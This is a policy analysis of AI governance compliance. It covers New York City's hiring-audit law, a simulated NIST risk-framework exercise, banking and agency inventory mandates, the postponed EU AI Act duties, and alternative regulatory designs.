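In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Wright and colleagues, who organized the search, removed false matches and asked the employers whether the students had missed anything.

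| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers published both documents. This doesn't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because an audit can be missing from an employer's website for several reasons, and the website doesn't show which one applies. The employer may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden a bad result.

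Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, because nobody knows how many the law covers. If the law covered only the 18 employers that published an audit, all of them met that requirement. If it covered half of the 391 employers, about 9% did, and if it covered all 391, 5% did. The study of 480 public AI failures had a similar problem.

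Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders have no way to check. One company said it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether. An employer may therefore have published no audit because the law changed its behavior. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

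The students sampled mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and searched only a few months after enforcement began. But Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and also found few audits. By November 2024, they had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, and had found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. We can't tell from that figure how many should have published an audit, because not all such software scores or ranks people, and employers that use it to do so may still fall outside the definition.

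### Auditing software that somebody else runs

Employers have to arrange the audit, but most of them lease their tools from vendors. The vendor runs the model and holds its training data, and typically neither the employer nor its auditor can inspect them directly. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

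The rules make the employer's task easier by letting a vendor pool data from several employers in one audit. But pooling can hide bias. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass the screening at one company, and the figures are reversed at another. Each company has an impact ratio of 0.5. Together, 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women pass, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes the city's guidance because the worked example in that guidance appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

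If an employer has too little real data, its auditor may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Results from such data may be unrelated to how the tool treats real applicants.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those applicants out of the calculation. If the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women also included 50 applicants of unknown sex, leaving them out would still give an impact ratio of 0.8. But if all 50 were women, the actual ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all (40 of 150 women selected) and 1.2 if it selected them all (90 of 150).

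Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the extreme case where all the missing applicants belong to a single group. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others.

Some companies described their results with far more confidence than the evidence allowed. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group and any information about missing data. One auditor gave a "pass" in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. An employer that repeats such claims to applicants usually has no way to check them.

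### When looking creates liability

If an employer publishes an audit that finds bias in its hiring tool, a federal agency or a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination case. Law360 reports that experts blame the law's ineffectiveness partly on the lack of a safe harbor, a rule that would protect employers from liability for publishing.

Suppose, hypothetically, that publishing a bad audit raises an employer's chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit by five percentage points, which costs the employer $250,000 on average. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If the city each year catches 1% of the employers that don't publish and fines them the maximum, not publishing costs $5,475 on average. The city would have to catch about 46% of them before publishing became cheaper.

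Wright and colleagues think that some employers reason this way, but their evidence is indirect. In the audits they collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid to have a covered tool audited and then declined to publish the audit. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

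Later evidence complicates this account. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so it is common for an audit to have one low ratio even if low ratios are rare overall. Still, many employers and vendors evidently published unfavorable numbers. Lawsuits also don't always cost more than fines. The federal settlement that Wright and colleagues cite as an example of greater liability was for $365,000, less than the city's maximum fines for a year.

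The employers that withheld an audit had at least tested their tools. But an employer that suspects its tool is biased can avoid creating any evidence of bias by concluding that the law doesn't cover it.

DLA Piper suggests a middle course, in which outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of existing audits. Legal privilege can protect a lawyer's advice from disclosure to an opponent, so a company can find and fix a problem without telling applicants or the city. This is better than not looking, but it still leaves the public record empty.

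A Connecticut law taking effect in October 2027 changes employers' incentive to test for bias. Under it, courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they evaluate discrimination claims, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Testing could therefore help an employer defend itself, though ignoring a bad result would presumably hurt its case.

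### What the city could see

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mostly by waiting for complaints. To complain, a rejected applicant has to know that the employer used an automated hiring tool. An employer that ignores the law is unlikely to have sent the notice that would have told them, so enforcement often can't begin.

A complaint also has to reach the department. For an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote it, work for a consultancy that conducts bias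 audits of hiring tools, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting of results. Nobody has fully investigated the potential violations.

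Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists. The department therefore reviewed only companies that had made some attempt to comply, and even among those it missed most of the potential problems.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations in the audit. It also said it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. But since three in four test calls were misrouted, the department would receive few complaints whether or not employers complied.

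In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to fill the gap. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation could help with technical questions, but the Washington Legal Foundation notes that the department did not consistently ask it whether particular tools were covered. Sources disagree on how far the department could act on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that it could enforce the law proactively but rarely did.

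The department may soon investigate more actively. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, under whom it has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, with algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities. It will still have to establish how an employer uses a tool before it can determine whether a missing audit is a breach.

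### Simulated managers and the NIST framework

A rule can also fail when the person who notices a problem has no power to fix it. Simons and Broniatowski explored this by simulating a consumer lender that follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A language model, GPT-5.5, played four roles: a senior executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the owner of an AI system.

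In each role, the model applied the framework to a conventional model that scores loan risk and to a language-model assistant for the underwriters who assess applications. The researchers posed three hard cases for each system: a borderline rejection with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, and staff who had drifted from the intended workflow and relied too much on the tool. They collected five responses for each of the 24 combinations of role, system and case, for a total of 120.

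A language model then scored the responses. All 120 received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks and identifying who was responsible for what. The scores differed on "governance value", which depended on whether the work would reach someone with authority and whether a decision would come back.

| Role | Responses with full governance value |
|---|---|
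| Senior executive | 30 of 30 |
| Business-line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

Only 22 responses received full marks for a plausible way to reduce risk, 17 about the scoring model and five about the assistant. A manager can change the scoring model's thresholds or check its error rates. Much of the assistant's risk comes from how underwriters use its suggestions, which is harder to observe and correct. None of the 20 responses about overreliance on the assistant received full marks for reducing risk.

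All 120 responses came from one language model, not from real managers, so these counts measure how consistently the model portrays people in these jobs. They can't show how often companies fail in this way. The effect of rank is also partly built in, because the scoring gave credit for a connection to authority, which executives have by definition. Simons and Broniatowski accept that the executives did not necessarily reason better, and interpret the pattern as evidence about who holds authority.

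The simulation is more useful as a test of the framework's text. The simulated system owners understood the framework and knew who was responsible, yet 27 of their 30 responses did not fully connect a warning to a decision. If real staff have the same difficulty, training them in the framework will not be enough.

Real managers would probably find the task harder. The researchers' prompts specified the AI system and its purpose, but a real manager might have to find these out if there is no inventory. A real system owner may also worry about losing their job if they report that a profitable tool discriminates, a risk the simulated owner didn't face.

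### How gaps combine

A company may have a capacity for some of its AI systems and lack it for others. For example, a hypothetical company with 100 systems has listed 70 of them, knows the provenance of 60, has mapped the data of 50 and monitors 20 for harm. A duty such as Article 26(5) of the AI Act, on monitoring and incidents, requires all four capacities, so the number of systems for which the company can fully perform it depends on how the gaps overlap.

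| Where the gaps fall | Systems with all four capacities |
|---|---|
| On the same systems | 20 |
| Independently of each other | About 4 |
| On different systems, in the worst case | 0 |

If the gaps fall on the same systems, the 20 monitored systems have all four capacities. If the gaps are independent, the share with all four is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.042, or about four systems in 100. In the worst case, all 20 monitored systems are among the 50 whose data nobody has mapped, so none has all four.

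The four capacities are unlikely to be completely independent, because three of them depend on the fourth, the inventory. If those three exist only among the 70 listed systems but are otherwise independent, the expected number of systems with all four is 70 × 60/70 × 50/70 × 20/70, or about 12. The worst case is still zero, because ten of the listed systems lack provenance, 20 others could lack a data map, and the 20 monitored systems could all be among those 30.

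Average coverage across the four capacities is 50% in every one of these cases, whether the company can fully perform the duty for 20 systems or for none. The average also doesn't show how many systems have no coverage. If the gaps fall on the same systems, 30 of the 100 have none of the four capacities, compared with about five if the gaps are independent. The company with the most fully covered systems may therefore also have the most systems it knows nothing about.

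The overlap also determines how much an improvement achieves. Suppose the company extends its monitoring from 20 systems to 30. If the gaps fall on the same systems, ten more systems gain the full set of capacities. If the gaps are independent, only about two more do, and in the worst case none does. A company that knows only its averages can't tell which of these results to expect.

Company surveys that cover each capacity separately can't measure how much the gaps overlap. An auditor could estimate this by choosing 30 of the 100 systems at random and checking each for all four capacities. About six would pass if the gaps fell on the same systems, and about one if the gaps were independent. Drawing a random sample is difficult because the company's inventory leaves out the 30 systems that nobody has listed.

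## Whether requiring a capacity brings it about

Suppose lawmakers know that most employers can't list their AI systems or say which models those systems run. They can impose duties that depend on this knowledge and expect employers to acquire it, or they can hold the duties back until employers are ready. Supporters of the two courses disagree about what organizations do when they face a deadline they can't meet, even if they agree about how large the gaps in employers' knowledge are.

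### The case for requiring it now

A company pays for its own AI inventory, but much of the benefit goes to other people. If the logistics company spends a month tracing its hiring tools, the people who gain most are the applicants whom a faulty tool would have rejected. Few companies will do this unprompted. Delaying a duty until companies are ready may therefore mean delaying it indefinitely, because companies prepare when they expect a duty.

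A legal deadline also helps people inside the company who already want to do the work. A data manager who asks for money to build a catalog competes with colleagues who promise new revenue, and usually has little to offer the board in return. The manager has a better argument if the company could be fined for missing the deadline.

Environmental lawyers call rules that require a capacity nobody has yet "technology-forcing". The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut some emissions by 90% within about five years, although they did not yet know how. Carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to their 1975 models, but the government extended the deadlines several times.

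Federal agencies' experience with AI gives some support to the view that requiring a capacity brings it about. Their published inventory of AI uses grew fivefold in two years, and the Small Business Administration, which had believed it had no AI to report, found 21 uses after it started asking its staff.

### The case for waiting, or for stages

An organization that must file an impact assessment by a deadline, but doesn't know what data its system uses, will probably file one anyway, writing in general terms or promising to find out later. The missing knowledge is then harder to notice because the file looks complete, and staff have spent time on the assessment that they could have used to trace the data. If nobody penalizes organizations that miss the deadline, organizations also learn that they can miss the next one.

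Supporters of this view can propose either delaying every duty or introducing the duties in sequence, so that some part of the work is always due. Lawmakers could first require a list of AI systems, then a list of the models and data behind the riskiest ones, and then monitoring of those systems. Since the other capacities depend on the list of systems, this order would let each stage use the results of the one before. It would also let a regulator check that list before relying on it.

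Introducing requirements in stages delays protection. Applicants whom a biased screener rejects during the first stage gain nothing from the employer's new list, and if regulators never introduce the later stages, the law may produce only the list.

### The governance inversion hypothesis

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes that paperwork can weaken control, which goes further than the usual complaint that it fails to improve control. The paper distinguishes governance formalisation, meaning visible structures such as committees, policies and reports, from governance control, meaning an organization's actual ability to decide how its AI systems behave and whether they run. It suggests that regulatory pressure can lead formalisation to grow while control shrinks.

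Frimpong describes four mechanisms, all of which could occur at a bank whose loan-scoring model starts to reject good applicants. The bank has divided responsibility among its legal, compliance, data and technology departments, so no single manager can switch the model off (fragmentation of authority). It has an ethics committee that can advise but not veto (symbolic governance expansion). It has bought the model, and perhaps its compliance software, from vendors who control the technical settings (externalisation of control). Each change needs several approvals, which delays the repair (authority paralysis).

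The paper offers a hypothesis and no new evidence for it. Frimpong describes the work as conceptual, does not test cause and effect, and presents six propositions for other researchers to explore. Some need revision before anyone could test them. The third links reliance on outside AI suppliers to a loss of control in highly regulated sectors, but it doesn't make regulation the cause, and an unregulated firm that rents all its software could lose control in the same way. The fifth is nearly circular because it predicts inversion in organizations with a lot of formal governance and little concentrated authority, and the paper lists both among the signs of inversion.

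The paper claims that AI governance roles are often advisory and short of resources, citing an article that Frimpong co-wrote. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't establish inversion, because those roles may have been just as weak before the rules existed.

A researcher could test the idea by measuring how long companies take to suspend a faulty AI system before and after a new rule, and comparing companies the rule covers with similar ones it doesn't. If the covered companies became slower relative to the others, that would support Frimpong. The AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, so researchers still have time to take the first measurement.

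Frimpong does not oppose regulation. The paper recommends giving the people responsible for AI a real veto, technical access and contractual rights to audit vendors, all of which a law could require.

### Thirteen years of risk data at banks

The longest test of the two positions comes from banking. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks found that their computer systems could not give them an adequate picture of their risks. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for banking supervision, published 11 principles, known as BCBS 239, for how large banks should collect and report risk data. The principles require much the same knowledge as data reach does for AI, since a bank has to know where its data comes from and be able to combine it quickly.

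The world's most important banks faced a deadline of January 1, 2016. A year earlier, 14 of 31 participating banks had already said they would miss it, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive.

The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports the most recent scores, from supervisors' ratings in June 2022. Two of 31 banks fully complied with all the principles, up from none in the previous assessment, and no principle had full compliance at every bank.

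The figure of two makes banks look worse than they were, because it excludes any bank with even minor work left on one of the 11 principles. Most ratings were "largely" or "fully" compliant. The trend is more worrying, because the average rating rose by only 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4 between 2019 and 2022 (Kutler, 2026, *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*).

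Average ratings for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports even fell slightly. The Basel Committee suggests a simpler explanation than Frimpong's inversion, which is that some supervisors had begun to inspect banks more closely and the pandemic had exposed unnoticed weaknesses. An organization's measured capacity can fall because its examiners have improved, and the same could happen to companies' AI inventories once somebody checks them.

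Banks risked little by missing the deadline. The Basel Committee (2023) notes that its decisions have no legal force, and some jurisdictions never wrote the principles into their national rules. Many banks set up compliance programs that were underfunded and got too little attention from their boards. That fits the argument for legal pressure, since the pressure here was weak. In 2023 the committee urged supervisors to consider fines, limits on payouts to shareholders, and extra capital requirements for banks that still lagged.

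The work also has to be kept up as systems change. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a newsletter without new scores, says that data lineage remains difficult because banks have old systems, scattered data and data flows that keep changing. A bank that traced all its data in 2016 would have had to retrace much of it after a merger. A company that keeps a list of its AI systems has the same problem whenever a vendor adds a feature.

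The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) describes progress on risk data as slow and the average score as no better than the year before. The ECB has adopted a strategy with defined steps for escalation, which covers all the banks it supervises. In August, the ECB (2026) warned that supervisors may impose binding requirements or take enforcement action if a bank does not fix a problem in time.

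The same supervisor, the ECB, got faster results on climate risk. In 2022, almost 80% of banks had only basic practices for managing climate and environmental risks, or none. The ECB set interim deadlines for 2023 and a final one for the end of 2024. By November 2025, it reported that the number of banks without the basic elements had fallen sharply.

The ECB could enforce these deadlines with penalties. A bank that misses a binding deadline can owe a penalty for each further day, for up to six months. According to Mondaq, the ECB's first disclosed climate penalty came in November 2025, for a bank that had not finished assessing how much climate risk mattered to it. Most of the improvement came before that penalty, so the prospect of one may have been enough to prompt it.

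The comparison favors stages with penalties, but it is imperfect. A bank can assess its climate risk with a team of analysts, while tracing its data may mean replacing computer systems that hundreds of departments use. The ECB is also describing the success of its own campaign, and it concedes that banks' modeling of climate risk is still immature. Roughly as a skeptic would expect, banks adopted the procedures quickly but were slower to produce reliable numbers.

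### Connected devices in US agencies

In December 2023 the Office of Management and Budget required civilian agencies to list their networked devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment, by the end of September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) checked 22 agencies two years after that deadline.

| Requirement | Agencies that met it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Had set up an inventory | 15 |
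| Were keeping it up to date | 11 |
| Had recorded all the required facts for each device | 10 |
| All of the above | 7 |

Seven agencies had no inventory at all, and 15 had failed at least one requirement, so saying that seven of 22 inventories were incomplete would understate the problem.

The trend is more encouraging. In late 2024, three of 23 agencies had finished their inventories, and ten more said they were on track to meet the deadline, FedScoop reported. GAO found that another six could give no date. The other four said they had finished by the time GAO published that earlier audit, according to MeriTalk, and one of those, the US Agency for International Development, has since closed. So the number of remaining agencies with an inventory rose from about six to 15 in under two years, without any fines. The real increase may have been somewhat different, because the earlier count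 relied partly on agencies' own reports.

A requirement can evidently get agencies to make a list, but it has done less to make them maintain it, since four of the 15 were not doing so. Agencies blamed technical difficulties, a lack of resources and competing priorities. OMB had also neglected the requirement. By September 2026, the last month of the fiscal year, it had not issued guidance for that year, so agencies had no current timetable.

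Uses of AI will probably be harder to list than devices, because a scan can find a thermostat by its address on an agency's network, but a recruiter's habit of pasting CVs into a chatbot has no such address.

### Lists of software components

A US executive order of May 2021 promoted software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program. Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili (2026) write in *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* that the order required them for software sold to federal agencies and sped up industry's adoption of them. In practice, however, OMB's 2022 guidance let each agency decide whether to ask a supplier for one. OMB withdrew that guidance in January 2026 and again left the choice to agencies.

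Suppliers therefore had no common deadline, and they mainly risked losing a sale to an agency that asked for a list. It's also hard to say what share complied, because no fixed group of products was ever required to have one. The same difficulty arises with New York's hiring law.

The need for such lists became obvious within months. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that more than 10 million projects included, often without their users' knowledge.

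Usable formats already existed before the order, an advantage that AI rules mostly lack. Volunteers had published the first version of SPDX in 2011, and a software security foundation had released CycloneDX in 2018. After the order, the US government defined the minimum contents of a list, and SPDX became an international standard the same year. Both formats have since added fields for AI models and datasets, but most people who publish models leave such information out. Buyers can spread a format quickly by requiring it, but they can't recover information that nobody recorded when training the model.

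The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will be a stronger test. From December 2027 it will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to document their software components and keep the record current, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Mandate | Issued | Deadline | Penalty | Latest known compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCBS 239, banks' risk data | January 2013 | January 2016 | None from the Basel Committee, varies by country | 2 of 31 banks fully compliant after nine and a half years |
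| ECB expectations on climate risk | Staged deadlines set after a 2022 review | 2023, then end of 2024 | Daily payments for up to six months | Sharp fall in banks without the basics within about three years |
| US inventories of connected devices | December 2023 | September 2024 | No fines | 7 of 22 agencies fully compliant after nearly three years |
| US software bills of materials | May 2021 | None common to all suppliers | Possible loss of a sale | No fixed group to measure after five years |
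| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 2024 | December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Not yet due |

None of these cases has a control group, so nobody can say how far banks or agencies would have got without a mandate. The two cases with the clearest evidence of slow progress also had weak penalties or none. They are evidence that a deadline alone won't create a difficult capacity, but they don't show whether a deadline with serious fines would. The faster progress on climate risk suggests that it might, at least for the procedural part of the work.

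### The postponed duties in the AI Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026. Weeks before that, the EU postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

When the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it said the main reason was that the public side was not ready. Official guidance and the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow were late, and several member states had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission argued that starting on time would raise companies' costs and risk making the duties less effective.

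The Commission contributed to this by missing its own deadline. The Act required it to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk by February 2026, but it issued only a draft, in May. The standards bodies were originally due to finish in 2025, but by October 2026 they had published one standard. So the EU had written a rule that assumed capacities in its own institutions as well as in companies. A provider that wanted to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what counted as an adequate risk-management system, and might have had to rebuild its system when the standard appeared.

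The Commission first proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the dates now in the law. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. A conditional date would have spared companies from duties they had no guidance on, but it would have let the bodies responsible for the delay decide how long it lasted. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the standards might still not be ready by December 2027.

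Critics replied that the delay would leave people unprotected as AI use spread. In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advise on and enforce EU privacy law, said they were concerned about how the delay would affect fundamental rights. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as those on transparency.

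Their suggestion is persuasive for the deployer duties in Article 26. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software ranks them, to keep logs it already holds or to name the person who oversees the tool. Supporters of the delay can argue that an employer with a borderline product may not know whether it is high-risk until the guidelines are final, but there is little reason to doubt the status of a CV screener, which the Act practically names.

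The delay also has a lasting effect, because it gives vendors 16 more months to put hiring tools on the market under the exemption for systems already on sale when the duties begin. A company that spent money to be ready by August 2026 got no advantage over one that had done nothing, which may make both slower to prepare for the next date.

The Act started in stages, with bans on certain practices first and duties for general-purpose models later. But lawmakers arranged the stages by type of rule, and did not use the extra time to have deployers build the capacities in order. The amendment does not require an employer to have a list of its AI systems by the end of 2026, for example, so an employer could reach December 2027 knowing no more about its AI than it does today.

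### Rules that depend less on self-knowledge

Lawmakers could also write rules that work even when an organization knows little about its own AI. Each design below takes some of the burden off the organization but requires somebody else to have a certain capacity.

| Design | Capacity it partly replaces | New capacity it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifiers for systems | AI inventory and model provenance, for tracing a system across records | Someone who decides when a changed system is a new one, and suppliers who pass the number on |
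| Purchasing gates | AI inventory, for new products | Buyers who recognize AI and can judge a vendor's answers |
| Duties on providers who can see usage | AI inventory and noticing harm | Providers who can tell which organization a user works for, and for what task |
| Complaint channels | Noticing harm | People who know AI was involved, and staff who compare complaints |
| Outside audit | The organization's assessment of itself, on all four capacities | Independent auditors with access, a standard, and a full list to sample from |
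| Protection for people who report gaps | Management's own search for gaps | Staff who recognize a gap and trust the protection |

Suppose the logistics company's CV screener had a registration number that stayed the same through every update and change of name, and the vendor had to print it on invoices and on notices to applicants. The company could find the screener by searching its accounts. An applicant could quote the number in a complaint, and an authority could connect that complaint with others about the same product at 50 employers. The EU is already introducing something similar for physical goods, called the digital product passport. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey of bills of materials, the passport will hold machine-readable data about a product for five to ten years after the product leaves the market.

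However, a number identifies a product better than it identifies the product's use. A general-purpose chatbot would have one number whether staff used it to fix spelling or to reject applicants. Somebody would also have to decide when an update had changed a system enough to need a new number, and a vendor might prefer to keep the old one if a new number meant a new assessment.

A purchasing gate bars an organization from buying a product until the vendor has supplied certain facts or met a standard. The person signing the contract can check a new product while the vendor is still eager to answer questions. The gate misses free chatbots and features added in updates, although checking again at each renewal would catch some of those features.

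US agencies have had such a gate for connected devices since December 2022. According to GAO, the law generally bars them from buying or using a device that falls short of federal security standards unless they obtain a waiver. In 2024, six agencies reported waivers, but five of them later said they should not have. By September 2026, no agency had reported one. This could mean that every device meets the standards, but the seven agencies without an inventory can't know that. For devices agencies already have, the gate depends on an inventory, even though it was supposed to make an inventory less necessary.

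Providers of hosted AI can see some uses of it that their customers can't. A chatbot company could tell an employer how many accounts use the employer's email domain, without naming anyone, which would reveal use that the employer's own survey had missed. The company wouldn't see models that run on laptops, and it couldn't easily connect an employee's private account to an employer. It might also have to read prompts to discover what people use the chatbot for, which would be a serious intrusion.

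Since January 2026, EU authorities have had a system for directly supervising technology suppliers that are critical to the financial sector. The ECB supports this but insists that it does not replace a bank's own management of its suppliers. The same would be true of AI, since the bank knows which customers lost a loan because of a model, while the supplier may know only how much the bank uses it.

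Complaint channels rely on the people affected to act first. Those people must be notified, and the office that receives their complaints must be able to recognize the relevant ones. New York City's hotline misrouted three-quarters of the test calls about hiring tools. An authority could run such tests on itself every few months at little cost. It would also need staff to compare complaints and look for patterns.

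Outside audit is currently the design with the most political support. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with President Trump to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in early December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check, which makes it harder to judge whether an auditing firm is competent.

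These commitments concern companies that develop AI or supply the chips for it, so they won't help the logistics company find the chatbots its recruiters use. Hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee a useful audit either. Frimpong argues that effective auditing needs authority, technical access, independence and the ability to intervene, and a company that pays its auditor can limit all four in the contract. The auditor also has to be free to look beyond the company's inventory, as GAO did at the IRS.

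Employees often know about a gap long before management does. The recruiter knows about the chatbot, and the administrator knows that the screener can open the sickness records. An employer can give its staff a month to declare, without punishment, the tools they use. A regulator could similarly give employers that report a gap a fixed period to close it before any fine. This offer would need a limit, or an employer could report the same gap every year instead of fixing it.

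Whistleblower laws protect staff who go outside the company. The AI Act extends the EU's existing protections to people who report infringements of the Act. But the Act does not require deployers to keep a general inventory, so an employee who reports only that the employer lacks one may not be reporting an infringement.
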